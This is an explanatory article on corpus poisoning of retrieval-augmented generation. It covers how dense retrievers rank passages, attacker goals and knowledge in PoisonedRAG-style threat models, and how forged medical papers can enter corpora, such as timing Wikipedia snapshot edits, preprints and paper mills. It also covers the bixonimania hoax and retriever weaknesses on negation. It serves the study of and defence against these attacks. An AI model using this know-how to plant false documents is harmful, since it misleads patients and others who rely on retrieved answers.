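# Corpus poisoning of dense retrieval with false but relevant documents, including forged medical papers

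## How dense retrieval works and what corpus poisoning changes

Corpus poisoning is an attack on AI systems that search a collection of documents, or corpus, before answering a question. The attacker adds documents written so that the search will return them for certain questions, without changing any of the system's models. The usual target is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model composes its answer from the user's question and the best-matching passages in the corpus. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and the medical assistant Clinfo.AI all use RAG. RAG became popular because a language model on its own has no information newer than its training data and sometimes generates false information. Retrieved passages help with both problems only if the corpus is current and reliable.

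### One question through the pipeline

A user might ask a dense retrieval system whether antibiotics shorten a common cold. They don't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The system does most of its work before anyone asks the question.

The operator first cuts the documents into passages. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words, each preceded by the title of its article. Medical collections are divided less evenly. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) split 18 textbooks into about 126,000 snippets but did not split the 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. A forged abstract would therefore enter such a collection as a single unit, with its title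 and invented findings together.

A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in Karpukhin and colleagues' system) that works like a set of coordinates: texts on related matters lie close together. The stored embeddings, arranged for fast search, make up the index. When the question about colds arrives, a query encoder turns it into a list of the same length, and the retriever scores each passage p against the query q:

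sim(q,p) = E_q(q)ᵀE_p(p)

Here E_q and E_p are the query encoder and the passage encoder. The raised T means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, which gives the inner product, or dot product. A dense retriever is a search model that ranks passages by the similarity of embeddings. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledged that more expressive formulas exist, but this one has a practical advantage because the passage embeddings do not depend on the question. The operator can compute millions of them in advance and, when a question arrives, only has to embed it and search for its nearest neighbours.

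The system gives the language model the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. Xiong and colleagues used 32 snippets by default, while many attack experiments use five. The system places the passages before the question, and the model answers from them and from what it learned in training. For the question about colds, the top-k would presumably contain trial reports and reviews on antibiotics for respiratory infections, and the answer would be no.

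### What the score rewards

The inner product of a query embedding and a passage embedding is larger when the two point in similar directions and when the passage embedding is longer. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths, so it depends only on the angle. For a query at (1, 0), the inner product is 2 for a passage at (2, 2) and 0.9 for one at (0.9, 0.1), so the first passage ranks higher even though it points 45 degrees away from the query. Cosine similarity ranks the second passage higher, by 0.99 to 0.71.

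Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* that the passages they had optimised against Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, ranked highly largely because their embeddings were very long. Switching from dot product to cosine similarity cut the attack's success from 99.4% to zero, but also lowered the retriever's ordinary accuracy from 56.7% to 49.8%. Cosine similarity offers less protection against a false passage that is really about the question, because its embedding already points in the right direction and doesn't need to be long to rank highly.

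Encoders learn what lies close to what through contrastive training. Each training example pairs a question with a relevant passage p⁺ and several irrelevant ones, p₁⁻, p₂⁻ and so on, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss

L = −log [ exp sim(q,p⁺) / ( exp sim(q,p⁺) + Σⱼ exp sim(q,pⱼ⁻) ) ]

The loss falls as the relevant passage outscores the irrelevant ones. Finding irrelevant passages takes almost no work, because in a batch of 128 questions, each question can use the passages that belong to the other 127. Karpukhin and colleagues also added, for each question, one passage that shared many of its words but lacked the answer, which is harder to distinguish from the relevant passage. For medicine, *MedCPT* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) took its relevant pairs from PubMed's search logs, using 255 million pairs of a query and an article that someone clicked on after typing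 it. In all of this training, the labels mark relevance, and no term in the loss measures whether a passage is true.

The older way to search is lexical. BM25, a standard formula since the 1990s, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for repetition and passage length. It would struggle to match "common cold" with an abstract that uses only the term "acute upper respiratory tract infection", but a dense retriever can make that match. Dense retrievers can also match terms that are related but distinct. Jin and colleagues noted that a search for the gene MAP3K3 in their own system also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7.

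Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the query and one passage together, to reorder the retriever's top results. The reranker must run separately for each query-passage pair, so systems apply it only to those top results.

### The test collections

Most corpus poisoning experiments use a few public collections. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries whose answers annotators marked in Wikipedia. On this collection, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever put an answer in the top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. MS MARCO pairs queries averaging about six words with 8.8 million passages from web pages. HotpotQA contains questions that need two Wikipedia passages to answer, from a corpus of 5.2 million.

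*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tests retrievers on 18 such datasets, three of them biomedical, that they were not trained on. In these tests, dense retrievers often did worse than BM25, while rerankers did best on average but needed a lot of computation.

The common benchmark for medicine is Xiong and colleagues' MIRAGE, a set of 7,663 multiple-choice questions from three medical examinations and two collections of research questions. It comes with MedRAG, a toolkit of corpora, retrievers and language models. Its results suggest how much an answer can depend on the corpus. With retrieved snippets, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% on PubMedQA, one of the research collections, but fell from 84.0% to 82.8% on US medical licensing questions. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and current models know more without retrieval, but it is still plausible that retrieval helps most when the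 answer is in a particular paper. A false paper would presumably do the most harm there too. A newer benchmark, *MRAG* (2026), covers English and Chinese and also finds that the choice of corpus strongly affects performance.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

If someone adds an abstract to the corpus about an invented trial in which antibiotics shortened colds by two days, the encoder embeds it like any other text. If its score for the question about colds puts it in the top-k, the language model receives it along with the genuine abstracts. The invented abstract is a poisoned passage, and because it imitates a scientific paper, it is also a forged paper.

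Researchers describe such an attacker by goal, access and knowledge. The goal in most recent work follows Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker picks target questions Q₁ to Q_M and, for each of them, a false target answer R₁ to R_M, and looks for a set of passages Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(Qᵢ; top-k from D ∪ Γ) = Rᵢ ]

The formula gives the share of target questions that return the target answer after the attacker adds Γ to the corpus D. The symbol 𝟙 equals one when the statement in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. A year earlier, Zhong and colleagues had presented the attack on retrieval under the name corpus poisoning, but with a different goal. They wanted a few passages to appear in the results for as many queries as possible, whatever the model then did with them.

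The attacker can only add passages, and cannot edit or delete what others wrote or tamper with the software. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a system in which the operator controls the retriever, the language model and the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), while the corpus takes in material from editors, indexers, third parties and internal contributors. The attacker also adds very little text. Zou and colleagues added five passages per question to a corpus of 2.7 million, and *DenialRAG* allows its attacker a single document. These attacks assume that the attacker can get a document in at all, which is far easier on an open wiki than in a curated medical database.

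Threat models differ most in what the attacker knows, and the labels for this are used inconsistently. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is plausible because many products use retrievers that anyone can download. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, but papers differ on what else that attacker lacks. In Zou and colleagues' version, the attacker cannot even query the retriever. The medical attacker in Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, can query it and inspect the embeddings it returns. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the type of retriever and the family of language model, but has no weights. Nearly all of these threat models also assume that the attacker knows the target question or something close to it, though this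 assumption gets less attention.

### Two measures of success

A poisoned passage has to reach the top-k and then change the answer, and researchers count success at either point. The retrieval success rate is the share of queries for which a poisoned passage reaches the top-k. The answer success rate is the share of target questions for which the model gives the target answer. Papers call both "attack success rate", which invites meaningless comparisons. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a poisoning attack as successful once the retrieved set contains any poisoned document, even if that document doesn't affect the language model's answer.

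| Work | What the attacker knows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Retriever's parameters and a sample of queries | A poisoned passage in the top 20 |
| Xian and colleagues | Embeddings, and the questions or paraphrases of them | The poisoned passage in the top 2 |
| Zou and colleagues | Target questions; the retriever's parameters in the white-box setting only | The target answer appears in the model's reply |

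Simple arithmetic ties the measures together. Let r be the retrieval success rate, g the share of target answers when a poisoned passage is present, and b the share when none is. The answer success rate is then

r·g + (1 − r)·b

Since the target answer is false, b is usually close to zero, so the answer success rate is roughly r times g. With a retrieval success rate of 90%, the answer success rate can be anywhere between zero and about 90%, depending on g.

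Poisoned passages can rank highly without changing the model's answer, as Zou and colleagues found when they compared attacks on Natural Questions. They inserted five poisoned passages for each question and measured the share of the top five results that those passages filled. Passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method filled 99% of those places, yet the model gave the target answer to only 1% of the questions. Those passages are strings of disconnected words and contain no claim for a model to repeat. Passages that stated the false claim in fluent prose, with nothing added to help them rank, filled only 48% of the places but produced the target answer for 69% of the questions. The second figure can exceed the first because it counts questions rather than passages, and a question may need only one of its five passages to be retrieved.

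Even two figures of the same kind may not be directly comparable. Retrieval rates depend on the cutoff, because a passage can reach the top 20 more easily than the top 2. Answer rates depend on the language model, the number of poisoned passages and how answers are scored. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When they checked the replies by hand for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the black-box figure fell from 97% to 92%.

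### Poisoned training data and injected instructions

Training-data poisoning also plants false documents, but in the data a model learns from. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this on The Pile, a popular training dataset. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with medical misinformation, which made the resulting models more likely to propagate medical errors. The corrupted models still did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks developers routinely use for medical models. According to the researchers' figures, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 generated articles of vaccine misinformation led to 4.8% more harmful content.

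That damage is in the model's weights, so the operator has no document to find and delete, and the falsehood is present in every system that uses the model. A poisoned passage affects only systems that search its corpus, and it stops influencing new answers when the operator removes it from the index. But it needs no training run, so it can take effect as soon as it is indexed, even if the attacker could never have tampered with the language model. The tiny percentages in the two literatures are also not comparable. Five passages in 2.7 million are about 0.0002% of the corpus, but that share hardly matters, because a poisoned passage competes only with the few passages near the same question.

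Prompt injection is closer to corpus poisoning, since it can reach the model by the same route. In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in text the model will read, for example to give a certain answer to a certain question. Corpus poisoning plants a false claim and relies on the model to treat it as true. Zou and colleagues tested both attacks on the same pipeline. On Natural Questions, the injected instructions produced the target answer for 62% of questions, and their own false passages did so for 97%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 93% and 99%. They also point out that detectors catch injected instructions at a high rate. A forged abstract about antibiotics and colds contains no instruction to detect, and its text resembles millions of sentences in PubMed.

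## How forged medical papers enter searchable collections

In experiments, researchers simply add the false passage to their own copy of the collection. A real attacker has to get past whoever maintains the collection, which is much harder for some collections than for others.

### Who can add a document

Anyone can publish a web page, and nobody checks first whether it is true. Once a search engine has crawled the page, a chatbot with web search can find it. The main remaining obstacle is ranking, because the page competes with everything else online about the same question. A false page therefore ranks more easily on a subject nobody else has written about than on one like antibiotics and colds, which health agencies and hospitals have covered extensively.

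Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo bad edits, often within minutes. Zou and colleagues still treat it as a realistic target, citing an estimate in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The estimate concerns the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. An attacker who can predict when an article will be captured can insert a false sentence just before. A volunteer may soon remove the sentence from the live article, but it stays in the snapshot and in every corpus built from that snapshot.

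Carlini and colleagues were writing about training data, but their reasoning carries over to retrieval because many search corpora, including the 21 million passages of Karpukhin and colleagues, come from the same snapshots. It applies much less to a system that searches the live encyclopedia. The 6.5% is a calculation rather than a count of actual edits, and it is an average over all kinds of articles. Articles on common diseases have many watchers and may be harder to change than the average suggests.

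A preprint server hosts papers that no journal has reviewed. Staff screen each submission before posting it but don't assess whether the findings are right. Preprints.org, for example, marks its papers as not peer-reviewed and disclaims responsibility for what they contain. Those notices are on the web page around the paper, so a system that splits the text into passages can easily lose them.

Anyone can read PubMed, but an individual cannot add a record to it the way an editor adds a page to Wikipedia. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the database, takes its records from publishers. Xian and colleagues argue that because PubMed is publicly accessible, "an attacker could potentially inject adversarial information into it", but the public access is only for reading. Most records come through MEDLINE, for which the library selects journals with the advice of outside experts,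 or through PubMed Central, its full-text archive, for which it assesses a journal's scientific and editorial quality before accepting it. PubMed Central also takes accepted manuscripts from authors whose funders require a deposit, and some preprints of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

The library selects journals, however, and does not check their articles one by one. Each accepted journal's editors and reviewers decide which of its articles enter PubMed, so a forged paper only has to get past the least careful journal. Xian and colleagues are right that false text can get into PubMed, but their argument from public access gives the wrong reason and makes it sound much easier than it is. Their experiments could not show whether false text would get in, because they inserted passages into a local sample of about 2 million abstracts. Each passage was a user's question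 followed by other text, such as an invented person's private details, which an editor would be unlikely to mistake for an abstract.

A hospital's private library would be the hardest collection for an outsider to reach. Xian and colleagues mention that an attacker could enter a fake patient's record into a medical database, but that takes an account on the hospital's system or an employee willing to misuse one. False documents can also arrive without an intruder when a hospital copies articles from PubMed Central into its library, since those articles include the journals' mistakes.

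| Collection | Who can add text | Who checks it first | How false text leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone | Nobody | The author or the host takes the page down |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Usually nobody; volunteers check afterwards | A volunteer undoes the edit |
| Preprint server | Anyone with a manuscript | Server staff, without peer review | The server withdraws the preprint |
| PubMed and PubMed Central | Publishers of accepted journals; some funded authors | The journal's editors and reviewers | The journal retracts the paper, but the record stays, with a label |
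| Hospital library | Staff and suppliers | Whoever the hospital appoints | The hospital deletes the document |

### An invented disease

The best-documented case of forged medical papers affecting chatbots' answers began as a teaching exercise. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in a language model's output. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she set out to turn a condition loosely mentioned online into one that models would present as a full-blown disease. She called it bixonimania, and it supposedly turned the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. According to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), she chose the name so that any doctor would recognise it as false, because "mania" is a psychiatric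 term that no eye condition would carry. Nature made the experiment widely known in April 2026, and most coverage in other outlets is based on its report.

Osmanovic Thunström's team first published two posts on the blogging site Medium, then posted two papers on Preprints.org. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) put the prevalence at 1 in 90,000 and reported a model that detected the disease with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) described a randomised trial of blue light. None of these authors exists. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city, Nova City in California, are also fictitious.

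Anyone who read the trial preprint to the end would have noticed that it was fake. *Bixonimania* says in its methods section that the team recruited "fifty made-up individuals". It lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and from the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Three of its nine references have the word bixonimania in their titles, which no genuine article could have had at the time. Preprints.org received the paper on a Saturday and posted it the following Monday. The machine-learning preprint took eleven days to be posted.

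The trial preprint's abstract omits most of the jokes. It mentions fifty participants, without calling them "made-up", and a significant increase in pigmentation. It also contains two errors that a specialist would catch. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and the affected participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale from I to VI. A system that indexes only abstracts would therefore store the false finding without the plainest signs that it is false. Splitting the full text into short passages could have the same effect, because the results and the funding statement would end up in different passages.

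Chatbots described the invented disease bixonimania as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. To Vima reports that Gemini also recommended seeing an ophthalmologist.

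Some human authors also relied on the forged papers. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. They studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical term for dark circles around the eyes, and found that patients with severe cases spent more time in front of screens. In discussing this result, they wrote, "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", and cited the trial preprint. The sentence passed what Cureus describes as multiple rounds of review by editors, peer reviewers and advisers.

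That sentence brought an invented disease into PubMed Central, although neither preprint had been published in a journal. A group of doctors had cited something that fitted their data, apparently without reading it, so nobody had to deceive the library or bribe an editor. The claim was also harder to recognise as false there, because the sentences around it were ordinary dermatology and did not mention the Sideshow Bob Foundation. Whether a search system picked it up would have depended on how the operator built the corpus. Banchhor and colleagues' abstract does not mention bixonimania, so a collection of PubMed abstracts like the one Xiong and colleagues compiled would have missed it. A full-text index would have stored it next to genuine remarks on screen time and eye strain, where a question about dark circles and screens might well retrieve it.

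Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026. According to the newsletter AI Central, an inquiry from Nature prompted the retraction, and neither the journal nor the preprint server had caught the fabrication before then. AI Central also corrects a viral thread's claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The 40 million figure is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

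### What the chatbots could have found

The dates don't fit several outlets' account that forged papers fooled the chatbots. The most detailed chronology of the chatbots' early answers is in Dnews' *Ερευνήτρια στη Σουηδία εξαπάτησε την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on Nature's report. The papers' dates come from the preprint server's records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Two posts about bixonimania appear on Medium |
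| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe bixonimania as a real condition |
| 15 April 2024 | Preprints.org receives the machine-learning preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The machine-learning preprint goes online |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity gives a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 |
| 6 May 2024 | The trial preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | Cureus publishes the paper that cites the trial preprint |
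| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the trial preprint |

Copilot and Gemini gave their first known answers two days before the server had received a preprint. If the dates are right, those answers cannot have come from the forged papers and most likely came from the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she had expected neither the blogs nor the preprints to be picked up, since there were so few mentions.

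Some answers may also have had no source at all. A language model may make up a description when someone asks about a disease name that is new to it. Copilot's phrase "intriguing and relatively rare condition" is general enough to have been made up this way. Gemini's answer is better evidence of a source, because it gave blue light as the cause, which nobody could guess from the word bixonimania. But according to Smithsonian magazine, some of the test questions mentioned eyelid discolouration from blue light, so Gemini may have taken the cause from the question.

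Perplexity's answer is far more likely to have come from live search than from training data. The prevalence it gave, 1 in 90,000, is in the abstract of the machine-learning preprint, which had gone online only the day before. No developer could have collected that abstract, trained a model on it and released the model in a day, but a search engine can index a new page within hours. The figure may instead have come from a Medium post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", but that post was only six weeks old, which still left very little time to train and release a model. Live search probably explains the other early answers too.

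Osmanovic Thunström had designed the experiment mainly with training in mind. She knew that developers train their models on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, and planted the disease where its crawler would find it. AI Central states that training pipelines took in the preprints, but offers no evidence. The claim could well be true of later models, since the pages had many months to enter their training data. Asking a model about bixonimania with its web search switched off would help to show whether its answers came from training or from search, provided the question revealed none of the details.

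The chatbots' later answers don't settle the question either. Straight Arrow News reports in *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* that in March 2026 Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe idea. Several chatbots corrected themselves after Nature's article. Live search would quickly produce such a correction, because the best matches for the word were now articles about the hoax, but developers may also have intervened.

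No one has shown that a dense index was involved in retrieving Osmanovic Thunström's pages on bixonimania. The companies' search systems combine several methods, and none of these systems would have needed embeddings to find the pages. Hardly any page contained the word "bixonimania" before March 2024, so a plain keyword search would have returned hers because there was little else to return. By contrast, a forged abstract about antibiotics and colds would have to outrank thousands of genuine ones.

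The invented disease did worse on questions that left out its name, which are closer to that situation. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. The case is good evidence that a few false pages can get into the answers of widely used products within weeks, but much weaker evidence about how false pages fare against true ones.

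### False material already in the journals

Unlike the Cureus paper, which cited a real document with absurd contents, a growing number of papers cite documents that don't exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked the references of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection. They reported in The Lancet in May 2026 that 2,810 papers contained 4,046 fabricated references, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The rate was about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, began to climb steeply in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 in early 2026, as HealthDay reports in *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. The share of affected papers is lower because one paper can contain several fabricated references.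 That share rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

These numbers depend on an automated system that counted references as fabricated when it could not find them in any database. The system's precision was 91% in a masked check of 500 entries by three reviewers, according to the letter as quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. About one in eleven flagged references may therefore be genuine. The check did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, so the true total could also be higher. Neither problem would easily explain a rise of more than tenfold.

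These fabricated references are not corpus poisoning, because they add no document that a retriever could return. The timing suggests that most of them come from AI writing tools whose output the authors failed to check. The audit is relevant here because it indicates how well journals screen manuscripts. Confirming that a cited paper exists is about the easiest check to make on a manuscript, and a program can do it. Confirming that a trial took place is much harder, because reviewers rarely see the raw data and never see the patients. A journal that prints references to nonexistent papers would therefore probably not notice a competently invented trial. The audit cannot show how often invented trials get through, because it does not cover the papers' findings or the manuscripts that journals rejected.

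Some wholly fake papers get published, mostly for commercial reasons. Businesses called paper mills produce them and sell them to students, scientists and doctors who need publications for their careers. Nobody knows how many such papers there are. Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the number in *Fake publications in biomedical science*. They sent questionnaires to authors, derived simple warning signs from the replies and applied them to a sample of 17,120 publications. These signs can support an estimate for a whole field, but they cannot prove that a particular paper is fake.

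The evidence about individual mills is stronger, and the review *How to fight fake papers* collects some of it. Abalkina (2023) identified 451 papers possibly linked to one Russian mill by looking for published articles whose authorship the mill had earlier offered for sale. Abalkina and Bishop (2023) examined six suspicious papers in the *Journal of Community Psychology* and noticed that the different reviewers of these papers always submitted their reports at the same time. Genuine reviewers don't do that, so someone had probably also arranged the reviews, which would remove the main barrier to getting a forged paper into PubMed.

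Customers of paper mills want a publication to list on their CVs and usually don't care what anyone believes about the subject, so mill papers aren't written to target a particular question. Many will never appear in the top k results for anyone's query, and those that do may have to compete with sound papers on the same topic.

Case reports are more exposed, since each describes one or a few patients, often with a condition that has little other literature. Retraction Watch (2025) lists six that journals retracted after its reporting. One described a young man with ectopia cordis interna, or "tin man syndrome", and according to the retraction notice its authors were "unable to provide the necessary documentation". Someone who searched for that condition would have had a good chance of getting this report because there was so little else to find.

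### What remains after a retraction

Retraction is the usual remedy for a false paper, but it was designed for human readers. PubMed keeps the record of a retracted paper and labels it, so anyone who opens the record sees the label. The retraction notice is a separate document. A search system that copied the article before it was retracted has only the old text and its embedding, and will keep returning them until the operator updates the index. An operator who downloads the article again must also attach the label to every passage cut from it, or the language model will receive the false claim without the warning.

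Preprints.org went further with the trial preprint and replaced its text with a statement that the content was fabricated. Anyone who builds a corpus from the site now will get the statement instead of the trial. But anyone could have copied the preprint for free in the 23 months before its text was removed, and the Cureus paper in the 16 months before its retraction.

Those two cases attracted Nature's attention. Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references, and that other papers and systematic reviews had already cited some of the nonexistent works.

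## Why retrievers rank false passages alongside true ones

Once a forged abstract is in a collection, being false does little to keep it out of the top-k results. Its similarity to a query depends on what it is about. An abstract reporting that antibiotics shorten colds is about the same question as one reporting that they make no difference, so a retriever that works as intended should rank both highly.

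Embeddings also change little when a small edit reverses a claim. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence from a notice about research grants. One version had "may be available", the other had "may very well be available", and their cosine similarity was 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98, although the sentences now contradicted each other.

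### Choosing between true and false sentences

In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested whether retrievers favour true statements. They used the FACTOR benchmark, in which each item has an opening sentence and four possible continuations, one true and three with a small error each. In an item about British Telegraph Acts, for example, the true continuation mentions a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one mentions a "Wireless Bill". The researchers used the opening as the query, with an instruction to find the factually correct continuation, and counted the continuation with the highest cosine similarity to this query as the retriever's choice.

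Most retrievers picked the true continuation for 25% to 35% of items, when guessing would give 25%. The language models that developers had turned into these retrievers scored 60% to 70%. Wu and colleagues scored the language models by which continuation was most predictable under each model, so some of the drop may come from the change of test rather than from lost knowledge. But a RAG system ranks passages by similarity, so any knowledge not reflected in the similarity scores doesn't affect the ranking.

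Wu and colleagues then increased the best retriever's candidates from four to 1,000 per item by adding continuations from other items. Its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. The added continuations, mostly on other subjects, lowered accuracy less than the original three false candidates, which were near-copies of the true one with an error in each. The retriever was much better at identifying continuations on the right subject than at identifying the true one.

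Even the correct choices depended heavily on wording. A retriever and a reranker were retested on items they had got right, after GPT-4.1 reworded the true continuations to resemble the opening as little as possible. Accuracy fell to around 30%. The test was severe because the false continuations kept their original wording, but a forged abstract that uses the everyday words of a patient's question could have the same advantage over a genuine one written in technical language.

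Whether a passage is true has some influence on its score, because retrievers inherit knowledge from the language models they are built on. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers, including two sizes of the recent Qwen3-Embedding model, on pairs of short sentences that differed only in the answer they gave. The more likely an answer was under a retriever's underlying language model, the more the retriever tended to favour the sentence containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

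The correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.13 to 0.30, when the expected answer appeared in a sentence about something else. For a question about where someone was born, for instance, that sentence might say the person worked in the expected city, while the competing sentence gave an unexpected city as the birthplace.

This bias could help or hurt a poisoned passage. A false answer to a textbook question would probably score slightly lower because the bias favors a different answer. On a new drug or a rare disease, the model may not favor any particular answer. A forged abstract that names the standard treatment but reports an invented harm from it might even benefit from the bias. The size of the effect in real abstracts is unknown, since Avigad and colleagues used template sentences and very short answers.

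### Negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023), the best-known test of how retrievers handle negation, contains 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that are almost identical except for a negation. In one pair, the first paragraph says that steel alloys replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that they replaced it there too. Crowdworkers wrote two queries for each pair, one that fits only the first paragraph and one that fits only the second. A retriever gets the pair right only if it ranks the correct paragraph first for both queries, which random ordering would achieve 25% of the time.

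Every dense retriever that Weller and colleagues tested scored below 12%, which is worse than chance. The two paragraphs had nearly identical embeddings, so a retriever usually ranked the same one first for both queries and got one of the queries wrong. The low scores therefore don't show that the retrievers preferred the wrong paragraph.

In *Reproducing NevIR*, Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models. Retrievers improved, but the largest gains came from rerankers.

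| Model | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, the system of Karpukhin and colleagues | Dense retriever | 6.5% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dense retriever | 22.6% |
| Random order | None | 25% |
| GritLM-7B | Dense retriever | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reranker | 65.2% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Language model used as a reranker | 77.3% |

People find the task easy. Three annotators ranked every query correctly in a sample of ten pairs.

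Training dense retrievers on negation helps them handle it but worsens their ordinary search. After training on NevIR's own examples, one retriever ranked about 50% of the pairs correctly, but its search quality on MS MARCO fell to 0.06, on a scale where 1 means that the right passage always comes first. Stopping the training at a better point kept the NevIR score at 48.9% and the search quality at 0.20. The training did not help the retriever with a different kind of negation, such as a query for Dutch flowers other than tulips.

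The scores do retain some trace of negation. *NSFL* (2026) compares a document's scores for a query and for its negated version, then amplifies the difference. This raised the share of NevIR pairs that models ranked correctly by 19% to 25%. However, the method needs a negated query. When someone asks whether antibiotics shorten colds, the negation that distinguishes the true abstract from the false one is only in the documents.

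Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, came closer to that situation. They took documents that support a claim and had a language model edit a copy of each so that it supported the opposite. In one document, the model changed a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal to say that it often remains elevated, and left the rest of the text the same. They produced 63,372 such pairs and recorded which version each search method scored higher.

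| Search method | Original scored higher, all edits | Original scored higher, edits under 2% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| Jina embeddings v5 (small) | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| BM25 | 68.8% | 83.9% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The two dense retrievers, both current models, gave the two versions scores that differed by a median of only about 0.01. Some of those near-ties may be justified, because the edits did not always work. In a sample of 120 pairs, one annotator judged that 88% of the edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim, but another put it at 58%.

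BM25 did better even though it has no access to meaning or truth. Abrishamchian and colleagues don't explain why, but the edits may have removed query words or made the document slightly longer, and either would lower the document's BM25 score. If so, BM25 would not have the same advantage against a false abstract written from scratch, which can contain all of the query's words.

Weak handling of negation also makes it harder to find evidence against a false claim. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system for a public competition that included finding PubMed abstracts that contradict a given medical statement. They developed it on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with abstracts that support or refute them. Their elaborate dense strategies scored 0.023 at finding contradictions, the score a system would get if the first contradicting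 abstract always ranked about 43rd. A design that started from BM25 scored 0.750.

BM25 was only partly responsible for that result, since the winning design also filtered sentences for phrases such as "no evidence of" and then ran a model trained to recognise contradictions. Still, a system that checks a forged claim with plain dense search may retrieve mostly more abstracts on the same subject, whether they support the claim or contradict it.

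### Short, early and literal matches

Other biases have nothing to do with what a passage claims. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in one feature at a time and compared their scores on 250 queries per feature. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that

- were shorter, even when both documents contained the same answer,
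- had the answer at the beginning rather than further down,
- spelled a name exactly as the query did, and
- repeated that name more often.

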